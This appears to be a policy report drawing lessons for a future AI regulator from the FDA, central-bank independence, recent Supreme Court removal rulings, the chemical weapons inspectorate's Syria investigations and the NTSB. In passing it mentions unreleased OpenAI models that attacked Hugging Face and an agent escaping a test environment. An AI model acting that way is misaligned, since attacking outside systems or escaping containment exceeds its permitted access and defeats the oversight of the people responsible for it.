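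On 30 November the administration chose Sara Brenner, an adviser to Kennedy, as acting commissioner. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary* (2026), an Associated Press report, says she is likely to please Kennedy's followers, many of whom want the FDA to act against vaccines and antidepressants. In April 2025 she had told vaccine officials to delay a decision on Novavax's Covid-19 vaccine. The FDA approved it a month later with new restrictions. She also helped run a scheme that speeds up approval of drugs the administration favours. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term.

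The effect on staff is harder to judge. In March 2025 the health department announced about 3,500 job cuts at the FDA and said it would spare drug reviewers. The agency's financial report shows the labour spent on prescription drug applications rose from 5,001 to 5,153 staff-years in the year to September 2025. But it fell slightly in the FDA's main drug centre. The figures also include paid leave, so they may count some people who had already lost their jobs.

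Outside advisers also lost influence. The FDA cancelled a March 2025 meeting of the committee that helps choose the strains for flu vaccines, and picked the strains without it. It also convened panels of experts it chose itself, outside the formal committee system, on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy. That September George Tidmarsh, then the head of its drug centre, said he wanted to stop asking committees about individual drugs. That would remove one of the few ways outsiders can learn that the FDA is about to overrule its experts, as it did with Aduhelm.

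According to Annenberg, the share of Americans confident that the FDA gave trustworthy public health information fell from 73% in September 2024 to 59% in August 2026. The share who were "very confident" fell from 23% to 11%. Confidence in people's own doctors hardly moved, so the drop was not simply a loss of faith in medicine.

### Industry money or politics

The timing suggests that politics is the main cause of the recent decline in trust. Drug company fees paid for 74% of drug application reviews in 2021 and 77% in 2025, which is too small a change to explain a sudden fall. Trust also moved in opposite directions in the two parties, which a change of president would explain but suspicion of drug companies would not. KFF, a health research organisation, found in 2025 that trust in the FDA for vaccine information had risen 10 points among Republicans since 2023 and fallen 19 among Democrats.

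Americans also distinguish between the FDA's staff and its leaders. In a February 2026 Annenberg survey, described in CIDRAP's *Poll*, 67% were confident in career scientists at the federal health agencies, but only 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders. Industry fees fund the salaries of many of those scientists.

Some evidence complicates this account. KFF recorded a fall in trust from 65% in June 2023 to 53% before Kennedy took office, according to NewsNation's *Public confidence in US health agencies declines, survey says*. In April 2026 only 36% told KFF they were confident the FDA could act without interference from outside interests. That question doesn't separate drug companies from politicians, so industry money may well help explain the low figure. These surveys are also mostly about health advice, so they don't show whether people would still trust the FDA to refuse a bad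 drug.

Industry funding and political pressure can also combine. During the latest fee talks, the FDA proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug in people overseas, as part of Trump's "America First" agenda. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that the industry got the penalty replaced with a $2 million discount for testing in the US. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut taxpayer funding for the FDA by $119 million and raise about $209 million more in fees.

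### An approval gate for AI models

The best reason to copy the FDA is that requiring approval before sale makes companies produce evidence. Drug companies pay for large trials because they can't sell their drugs without them, while AI developers still largely decide what to test and who sees the results. A delayed launch would also cost a rich developer more than most fines. Approval before release matters more for some AI models than for drugs, because a regulator can recall a dangerous pill but nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are published.

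The power to block models before release might also help an AI regulator build a reputation, as blocking thalidomide did for the FDA. But Kelsey's decision made her famous because the drug was sold elsewhere and caused obvious harm there. If an AI regulator blocked a model everywhere, people might never learn whether the decision was right.

The AI Now Institute points out that deciding where to require approval is much harder for AI than for drugs. Almost any large company that builds software could count as part of the AI market, and many others adapt models they bought. A rule that applied only at the point of sale would also have missed the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, because they were unreleased. The FDA deals with a similar problem by controlling human trials as well as sales. An AI regulator could likewise require permission before a company used a powerful model internally.

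In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. The product is hard to define, nobody knows the full range of possible harms, those harms can spread from one system to another, and many organisations help build and deploy a model. A drug trial tests whether one pill helps patients with one disease, but people use the same AI model for thousands of purposes. But Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable.

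Speed is another obstacle because developers release several models a year, so a model could be replaced before a ten-month review ended. A much shorter deadline would make the regulator useful to industry but could lead to the rushed decisions that Carpenter found at the FDA.

American courts have also become less willing to defer to agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute recommends that Congress state explicitly what a new AI agency may decide, though it warns that even explicit authority might not survive a legal challenge.

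The FDA's recent experience suggests that the greatest danger is a president who uses approvals to reward friends. If the White House can speed up approval of drugs it favours at a century-old agency, it could do the same for a favoured AI developer at a new one. User fees with fixed deadlines would weaken an AI regulator, but letting the president replace its commissioner at will would weaken it more.

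## Central banks and protection from dismissal

Central banks offer the best evidence on whether protecting officials from politicians makes those officials more credible, and on how much it weakens democratic control. An AI regulator whose leaders a president can dismiss at any time will have trouble persuading people that it approved a model on the evidence. Central banks face the same suspicion about interest rates, and most rich countries deal with it by making the bank's leaders hard to remove. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court let Congress keep protecting the Federal Reserve's leaders in this way, but not the leaders of ordinary regulators, which would almost certainly include a new AI regulator.

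### Why governments tie their own hands

Lower interest rates make borrowing cheaper, which raises spending and employment fairly quickly, while most of the extra inflation comes later. A government close to an election therefore has a reason to cut rates too far. But workers and companies learn to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon built a model of it in 1983. In a common textbook version, inflation settles at:

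*inflation (%) = w × b × k*

Here *w* is the weight the government puts on output relative to inflation, *b* is the percentage by which one point of surprise inflation raises output, and *k* is the percentage by which the government wants output to exceed its sustainable level. If *w* and *b* are both 1 and *k* is 3, people come to expect 3% inflation, the government delivers it, and output stays where it was.

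In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving control of interest rates to someone who cares less about output than the government does. If that person's *w* is one-third, inflation falls to 1% and output is no lower on average. But this person will also do less to soften a recession.

The arrangement fails if the government can overrule or replace the central banker whenever an election approaches. Governments use four main devices to stop themselves:

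- **A long fixed term.** The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president who waited for terms to expire would fill about two seats in four years.
- **Protection from dismissal.** A president can remove a Fed governor only "for cause".
- **A separate budget.** The Fed sets its own budget and doesn't have to ask Congress for money.
- **A narrow goal that outsiders can measure.** The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and the governor must explain any miss of more than one percentage point in an open letter.

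In Britain, elected politicians set the goal and the central bank decides only how to meet it. The US testing centre for AI, which lost two directors within months, has none of these protections.

The idea of shielding a central bank from politics is much older than the economic research on it. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. It then chartered a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders, as Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court's ruling on the Fed. Alexander Hamilton wanted the same for the national bank that Congress created in 1791. He feared that suspicion of political manipulation, even if unfounded, would "continually corrode the vitals of the credit of the Bank".

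### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence on central bank independence and inflation in 1993. They scored the central banks of 16 rich countries from 1 (least independent) to 4 (most independent) and compared the scores with average inflation between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and had inflation of about 3%. New Zealand scored 1 and had 7.6%, while Spain scored 1.5 and had 8.5%. Countries with more independent central banks did not grow more slowly or have higher unemployment.

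A comparison of 16 countries can't show that independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the same year that a strong financial industry, which usually dislikes inflation, could produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as political stability and openness to trade. In 2010 Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies and found signs that journals had favoured striking results, but a link between independence and low inflation remained after they corrected for this.

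Research suggests that legal independence matters less than whether governments respect it. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor changed was a better guide to inflation. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues reported in 2008 that central bank reforms worked best in countries with moderate limits on the executive, because governments under weak limits could ignore the new law and countries with strong limits had less to fix.

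Turkey is a recent example of what can happen without protection from dismissal. President Erdoğan gained more control over the governor's appointment in 2018 and removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after a large rise in interest rates. The lira fell sharply. The bank later cut rates while prices were rising fast, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. High energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain some of that inflation, but other energy importers had far lower inflation.

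### Independence did not save trust in the ECB

Public trust is useful to a central bank. Dimitris Christelis and colleagues found in 2020 that Dutch households with more trust in the European Central Bank (ECB) expected lower inflation and were less uncertain about it. But independence doesn't guarantee this trust. EU treaties protect the ECB so strongly that changing its status would normally require every member state to agree. Yet in the EU's regular opinion surveys, the share of people who said they tended to trust the bank fell from about half in 2007 to about a third by 2013, even though inflation had stayed fairly close to its target on average.

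Michael Ehrmann and colleagues attributed much of the fall to the worsening economy, troubled banks and a wider loss of trust in EU institutions. Felix Roth and colleagues linked it to rising unemployment. The bank had also taken on work that had little to do with interest rates. It helped monitor whether Greece met the conditions of its rescue loans, and in August 2011 its president and his designated successor wrote to the Italian government asking for budget cuts and changes to labour law.

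The ECB's experience fits Schmidt's argument that good process does not make people overlook bad results. Voters judged the bank on employment as well as inflation, and could not vote its leaders out. An AI regulator could likewise meet its statutory goal and still lose trust if people blamed it for harms the statute does not mention.

### Tucker's tests for unelected power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give so much freedom to officials whom nobody elected. Expertise is not enough for him, because a minister can take advice from experts and still make the decision. The justification he accepts is that politicians would otherwise find it hard to keep a commitment that the public wants them to keep. In outline, his tests are:

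1. The legislature can state the goal clearly enough to monitor progress.
2. The public's preferences about that goal are fairly settled.
3. Elected politicians would have trouble sticking to it themselves.
4. There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work.
5. The agency will not have to make major choices about values, or about who gains and who loses.

Tucker also wants the legislature to set the limits of the agency's powers and the procedures for using them. The agency should publish the principles it will follow in making decisions, and the law should settle in advance what happens in an emergency.

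Ordinary interest-rate decisions pass most of these tests, though low rates help people who own houses and shares more than people who don't. The ECB's advice on Italian labour law is much harder to defend under the fifth test.

An AI regulator with a general duty to keep AI safe would comfortably pass only the third of Tucker's tests. It would pass that one because a president has obvious reasons to rush a national champion's model or punish an unfriendly developer. It would do less well on the others because legislatures have not settled how much risk is acceptable, safety tests are unreliable, and delaying a model that could speed up medical research but also help attackers is partly a choice about values. A regulator with a narrower job, such as checking whether a model has passed safety tests that elected politicians approved, would do much better on Tucker's tests.

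### Two objections to independence

In *The Myth of Independence* (2017), Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel doubt that central banks are as independent as their statutes suggest, and argue that the Fed and Congress depend on each other. Congress can rewrite the Fed's statute and tends to do so after economic crises, often giving the Fed more power in return for more accountability. Congress has kept the Fed partly because politicians can blame it for a bad economy. On this view, the Fed stays independent only while enough politicians benefit from its independence.

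Legal protection still has some value, because changing a statute requires both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature, whereas dismissing an unprotected official requires only a letter. An attempt in Congress to abolish the audit regulator, the PCAOB, failed in 2025, but the SEC replaced most of its board.

The other objection is constitutional. The US Constitution gives executive power to one president, whom voters can remove. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court's ruling on ordinary regulators, Roberts argues that voters cannot know whom to blame if the people enforcing the law don't answer to the president. He adds that officials whom the president can't dismiss are still subject to politics, because they become more dependent on Congress. He supports this point with a quote from a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.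 Binder and Spindel's history of the Fed also supports it.

The argument is strongest for decisions about values, which voters have a good claim to control. It is weaker for findings of fact, since winning an election doesn't make a president right about whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Elections are also an imprecise remedy for a company that suffers because the president dislikes it.

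Even Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, warned about this last problem. He wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but then face a hostile rule from another and prosecution by a third. Congress would also struggle to take the powers back, because a president could veto the attempt.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

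For 91 years, American law allowed Congress to protect the leaders of many regulators from dismissal. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with competition and consumer protection. By law, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

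In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court sided with Humphrey's estate. Nine years earlier, the Court had ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster at will, but it treated the FTC differently because the agency's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". Congress relied on the ruling to create or strengthen dozens of independent commissions.

President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

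On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against Slaughter by 6–3 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. It identified three kinds of executive power at the FTC:

- writing rules that have the force of law
- investigating companies and deciding cases against them in-house
- suing companies in federal court for penalties and other remedies

The Court held that the president must be able to dismiss the commissioners at will because they exercise these powers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that other safeguards mean little without protection from dismissal. For example, the law stops one party from holding more than three of the FTC's five seats, but a president can now dismiss every member from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two members left.

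### Why Lisa Cook kept her job

The same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Fed governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while she fought her dismissal. According to Fortune (2026), a federal housing official accused her in August 2025 of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies. Less than 30 minutes after the official posted his accusation online, Trump posted that she must resign. Five days later he sent her a letter of dismissal. No president had previously tried to dismiss a Fed governor in the bank's 111-year history.

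The Court held that judges can review whether a president has proper cause for removing a governor. It set "a substantial threshold" for cause, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Before being dismissed, a governor must get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, none of which Trump's post gave Cook. A written exchange is enough to meet these requirements.

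Her position is still uncertain because the ruling was interim. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify dismissal, and it said Trump could try again with the proper procedure.

The majority treated the Fed differently from the FTC because of the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, which were largely free of presidential control. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that those banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, as the Fed does. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). They have a point, since the Fed, like the FTC, writes rules for private companies and enforces them. The practical case for the exception is much stronger than the historical one, because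 doubts about the Fed's independence could disrupt the whole economy.

### What Congress can still give an AI regulator

The Congressional Research Service suggests that other agencies may need a precedent from the country's founding era to qualify for similar protection. Nothing from the 1790s looks much like AI regulation. The rulings therefore leave Congress with these options:

| Possible feature of a federal AI regulator | Position after June 2026 |
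|---|---|
| Protection from dismissal for leaders who write binding rules, decide cases against developers or sue them | Almost certainly unconstitutional |
| Fixed terms and seats for both parties | Congress can include them, but the president can dismiss members early |
| Senate confirmation, minimum attendance and supermajority votes | Apparently still available |
| Protection for a body that only investigates and reports | Open question |
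| Protection for judges on a separate tribunal, like the US Tax Court | Open question |
| Placing the regulator inside the Fed to share its protection | The Court declined to endorse this |

Attendance and voting rules could restrain a president to some extent. If decisions by a five-member AI commission needed four votes and no party could hold more than three seats, the president's party could not act alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that such rules might slow an agency or stop it from acting. That would be a serious weakness after an AI incident. A president who wanted no regulation could also dismiss enough members to paralyse the commission.

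The leaders of a body that only tests models and reports to Congress have a better chance of real protection from dismissal. The Court contrasted enforcement with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. But it did not say that Congress can protect every investigator. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies whose independence the ruling might end. Giving the body power to make developers hand over their models would probably increase the legal risk, because the majority regards carrying out a mandate from Congress "against private parties" as executive. So under American law, a testing body may have to give up the power to demand access to models if its leaders are to be protected from dismissal.

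Job protection for the regulator's staff is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service says the Court left open whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers appointed by agency heads. Gorsuch noted that the administration had already moved to exempt tens of thousands more government posts from the usual civil service protections. An evaluator in one of those posts might hesitate to sign a report that the White House disliked.

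Congress could still give an AI regulator a separate source of money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld such funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Fed. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, chosen by Trump, told the Fed he would take nothing for the next quarter. Separate funding protects a regulator's budget from Congress, but the regulator's own head can still refuse the money.

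The rulings concern the president's control of the federal executive, so they do not stop a state from protecting the leaders of its own AI regulator from dismissal. They also do not let the president dismiss the head of a private evaluator such as METR.

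## Chemical weapons inspectors and the power to assign blame

An AI oversight body that investigates incidents may eventually have to name the company or government responsible. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gained the power to assign blame partway through the Syrian war, so its record helps show whether a technical verifier loses trust when it starts doing so. Its record also helps show how well inspection works between rival states, which have no common court or president to enforce the results.

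### How the inspections work

The OPCW has worked in The Hague since 1997 to enforce a treaty that bans chemical weapons. All 193 member states sit in its Conference, and 41 of them serve on its Executive Council at a time, in rotation. Its professional staff, the Technical Secretariat, carries out the inspections.

Members declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors check the declarations on site and watch the weapons being destroyed. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, because a chemical used in ink can also be used to make mustard gas. If samples leave the country, at least two approved laboratories analyse them.

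A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. The inspected country can protect its secrets by covering equipment or by limiting the inspectors to a few rooms they pick at random. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because an accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

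### Whether, but not by whom

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Other countries removed and destroyed the chemicals it declared, but reports of attacks continued, many of them with chlorine. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate. The OPCW could say only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who had used them (UN News, 2018).

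In 2015 the UN Security Council gave the job of naming perpetrators to a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. Russia, the main military ally of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, voted for it. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) reports that the investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also blamed the Islamic State group, one of Assad's enemies, for attacks in two other places.

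Russia let the Security Council renew the investigation in November 2016, even though the investigators had already blamed Syrian forces. But Russia vetoed sanctions based on those findings in February 2017, and that October and November it vetoed further renewals, which ended the investigation. The October veto came two days before the investigators published their conclusion on Khan Shaykhun. Russia argued that the Council should have waited for the report, and later complained that the investigators had not visited the town.

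### The votes on blame and punishment

Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's Conference, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 they proposed that the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria that the joint investigation had not reported on. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records the votes for and against, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, gives the number of abstentions. The 2021 figures, for a later decision to punish Syria, come from DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*.

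| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Support among votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018: name perpetrators in Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% |
| April 2021: suspend some of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85% |

Both proposals passed comfortably, but neither had the support of half the members, which is a serious division in an organisation that prefers to decide by consensus.

Syria's ambassador called the 2018 decision politicised and said the treaty gave no legal basis for it (Al-Sabbagh (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*). Russia's delegate also complained of politicisation and warned of a future split in the OPCW (Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). The legal objection is not very strong, because the treaty requires the Conference to review compliance, and its rules on alleged attacks already required inspectors to report any findings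 that might identify a weapon's origin. But a permanent team that looks for perpetrators goes well beyond that, and the majority was clearly getting round a Russian veto.

Some of the opposition had little to do with protecting Syria. India, South Africa and Botswana voted against the decision, although Botswana had just helped defeat three of the critics' five proposed amendments.

The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It establishes facts, while the OPCW's member states decide whether a country has broken the treaty and what to do about it. In April 2020 the team published its first findings, on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin bombs in two of the attacks and a chlorine cylinder on a hospital in the other. At least 106 people were affected, according to figures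 in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021).

The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, and to correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. This was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021). The penalty was still mild, because Syria was already defying the organisation in which it lost its vote.

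Oman Observer's *Syria stripped of rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that China, Iran and Russia were among the 15 countries that voted against the suspension. The number of opponents had fallen by nine since 2018, so the team's first findings did not lead to wider opposition. But abstentions rose by eight. Many governments apparently wanted neither to defend Syria nor to join in punishing it.

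### The dispute over Douma

The Fact-Finding Mission's most disputed report concerned an attack on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a rebel-held city that government forces were about to retake. A week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government targets in response. Those governments therefore had a stake in inspectors confirming the attack, while Syria and Russia said that Assad's opponents had staged it.

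In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma. It had no mandate to assign blame, but the evidence included two gas cylinders, one on a roof and the other in a bedroom under a hole in the roof. If they had fallen from the air, the government's side would be the suspect, because the rebels had no aircraft. An AI investigator could have the same difficulty, because a report that an agent escaped from a company's test environment also identifies the company.

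Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with the official account. In an engineering assessment that leaked in May 2019, Ian Henderson concluded that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The other inspector had complained in an internal email that edits to a draft of an earlier report misrepresented the evidence. Critics of the final report argued that laboratories had found only traces of the relevant chlorine compounds, which might have had an innocent source. They also said that toxicologists the team consulted had doubted that chlorine explained the victims' symptoms, and that managers had kept these doubts out of the published reports.

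The OPCW commissioned an inquiry, which found in February 2020 that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and lacked much of the evidence. He said the other inspector had left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Henderson, who had been to Douma, disputed this account of his role. The inquiry was about the leaks, so it could not settle whether the inspectors were right about the cylinders or the chemistry.

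The Investigation and Identification Team spent two years on Douma and reported in January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. One ruptured on top of an apartment building and quickly released chlorine in very high concentrations, killing 43 people whom the team could name. The other leaked slowly and mildly affected the first people to arrive.

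OPCW (2023) lists the evidence behind this conclusion, including 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples and more than 19,000 files. The team also used computer models and test drops of cylinders, which directly addressed Henderson's argument. It checked whether the chemical results could fit a staged attack. Very high concentrations of chlorine could help explain why people died so quickly. The team pursued the alternatives that Syria and other countries suggested but "was unable to obtain any concrete information supporting them".

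This is much stronger evidence than the leaked assessment, because the team had years of further analysis and tested rival explanations. But Syria refused the team access to the sites, the published report has redactions, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The OPCW was also checking its own earlier work. It would probably have convinced more people if it had published the inspectors' objections, with a technical answer to each, in 2019.

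### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities accepted all the OPCW's powers, including its power to assign blame. Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, describes the change in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Inspectors returned in March 2025. Besides 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the weapons programme.

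By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026). Some samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. That month the inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Syria's state news agency said in October that the country had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

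Syria's cooperation has not resolved every problem. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. At the end of June 2026, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had found in Syria's declaration were still open. Even so, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July, with 67 countries sponsoring the decision, DW reports. The 2021 decision had required Syria to resolve all these problems first, but the Conference had since let the Council take progress into account. Rewarding real cooperation is sensible, though Assad's former allies could fairly say that the OPCW relaxed its conditions for a friendlier government.

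The discoveries confirm what inspectors had said for years, that Assad's government had not declared all its chemical weapons. They do not show who dropped the cylinders on Douma. Flight records or military orders from April 2018 might show this, if they survive among the documents. In January 2025, medics from Douma told the news agency AFP that Assad's government had pressured them into denying the attack. Their account weakens the claim that the attack was staged, although witnesses may also feel pressure to please the new government.

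The attribution team has benefited too. In January 2026 it blamed the Syrian air force for a 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita that injured 35 named people, according to *Syria* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026) reports that Syria had cooperated with the team for the first time.

### Did naming the guilty cost the OPCW its trust?

Russian hostility to the OPCW began before its members gave it the power to assign blame. In April 2018, two months before the vote, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car near the OPCW's headquarters. Russia denied that they were spying. The OPCW had just confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, without saying who had used it.

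Western governments have also put political pressure on the OPCW, even when its work was purely technical. In 2002 the United States led a campaign against its first director-general, José Bustani, who wanted to bring Iraq into the treaty. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

Syria's change of position after 2024 is the clearest evidence that governments were mostly defending themselves or their allies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* reports that Syria called a finding against it "fabricated" in 2021. Under a new government, Syria helped the team that made the finding. But the new leaders fought Assad and benefit when investigators blame him, so their cooperation doesn't prove that they would accept a finding against themselves.

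Attribution probably did some damage of its own. India's opposition and the many abstentions suggest unease among countries with less at stake, though votes measure trust only roughly because governments also trade them and follow their allies. The 2018 vote also gave Russia a procedural complaint that it could repeat about every later finding. The new power made the Fact-Finding Mission's reports matter more, because a finding that an attack had happened could now lead to a named culprit and a penalty. Still, the fight over attribution seems to have been more a result of the split over Syria than a cause of it.

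### Lessons for AI agreements between rivals

If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous AI, they could borrow parts of this system. Laboratories in different countries could repeat each other's tests, and inspectors could check declared data centres while the host protected its commercial secrets. The two governments would also need to decide in advance who may assign blame after an incident and whether either can block an investigation, as Russia did when its veto ended the joint investigation just as the findings became most damaging to an ally.

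Access would matter even more to AI inspectors than it did to the OPCW in Syria. The OPCW could investigate Douma without visiting the sites again because it had samples, videos and survivors. Most of the evidence of an AI incident may be in the developer's logs, and a government could copy a model's weights to a data centre that inspectors didn't know about. For more than a decade the OPCW could tell that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it found many of the missing weapons only after the government fell. AI inspectors might likewise be able to report that a country's declaration was incomplete but not find what it had hidden.

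## Which powers to give an AI oversight body

An oversight body's mandate gives it powers and a standard to apply, and the body needs a way to measure whether anyone has met that standard. The six older cases differ in their powers, standards and methods of measurement.

| Body | Power it held | Clarity of its standard | Quality of measurement | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | Binding rulings, but no means of enforcing them | Low, because judges disagree about what the constitution means | None that both sides accept | Survived *Bush v. Gore*, fell after *Dobbs* |
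| US audit regulator | Inspect, set standards, fine and bar auditors | Fairly high | Fairly good, but relies on inspectors' judgement | Investors reacted more strongly to company accounts |
| Gujarat's pollution auditors | Report to a board that could close factories | High, with numerical limits | Poor until other teams repeated the readings | The board ignored the old reports, but the reformed ones were far more accurate |
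| US drug regulator (FDA) | Keep a drug off the market | Fairly high | Good for most drugs, poor for a few such as Aduhelm | Rose after thalidomide, fell after January 2025 |
| Central banks | Set interest rates | High where there is an inflation target | Good | Depended heavily on the economy |
| Chemical weapons inspectors (OPCW) | Inspect and, since 2018, name perpetrators in Syria | High | Good with samples, weaker without access to the site | Governments split, mostly along existing lines |

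Strong powers were easiest to defend where outsiders could check the body's work. A second team could repeat a smoke reading in Gujarat, and anyone can compare British inflation with the 2% target. Officials got into more trouble when they went beyond a clear standard, as the European Central Bank did when it advised Italy on labour law.

But a clear standard and good data didn't guarantee trust. The same bank lost support when unemployment rose, and the FDA lost support after a change of president.

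The cases conflict on whether the body that finds the facts should also impose the penalty. The FDA does both, and it
became respected by refusing to approve a drug. In Gujarat, the auditors only reported and a separate board imposed the penalties, which worked well once the auditors were honest. The audit regulator also does both, but the research on it can't show which of its powers persuaded investors.

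### Investigators who cannot fine

American air accident investigation is the best-known example of separating investigation from enforcement. Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents in other kinds of transport. The NTSB describes itself as having "no regulatory or enforcement powers". It works out the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, often to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules.

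The NTSB does have strong powers over evidence. It can impound wreckage, test it and read flight recorders, and its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises the statute. Airlines, manufacturers and the FAA contribute experts, but under guidance from the NTSB (2024), only the board analyses the evidence and determines the cause. The NTSB gives a good reason for its independence: it often has to investigate whether a transport regulator helped cause the accident. An AI regulator would have the same conflict of interest if it had to investigate a disaster caused by a model it had approved.

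Courts cannot admit the board's analysis or its finding of probable cause as evidence, so a company has less reason to dispute every sentence. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, considers this separation of operators, regulators and investigators essential, because without it operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them. The paper also cites Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate AI incident reports from liability and create independent investigators. The EU's AI Act currently makes providers investigate their own incidents. It also lets the Commission decide whether to intervene over a general-purpose model, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes.

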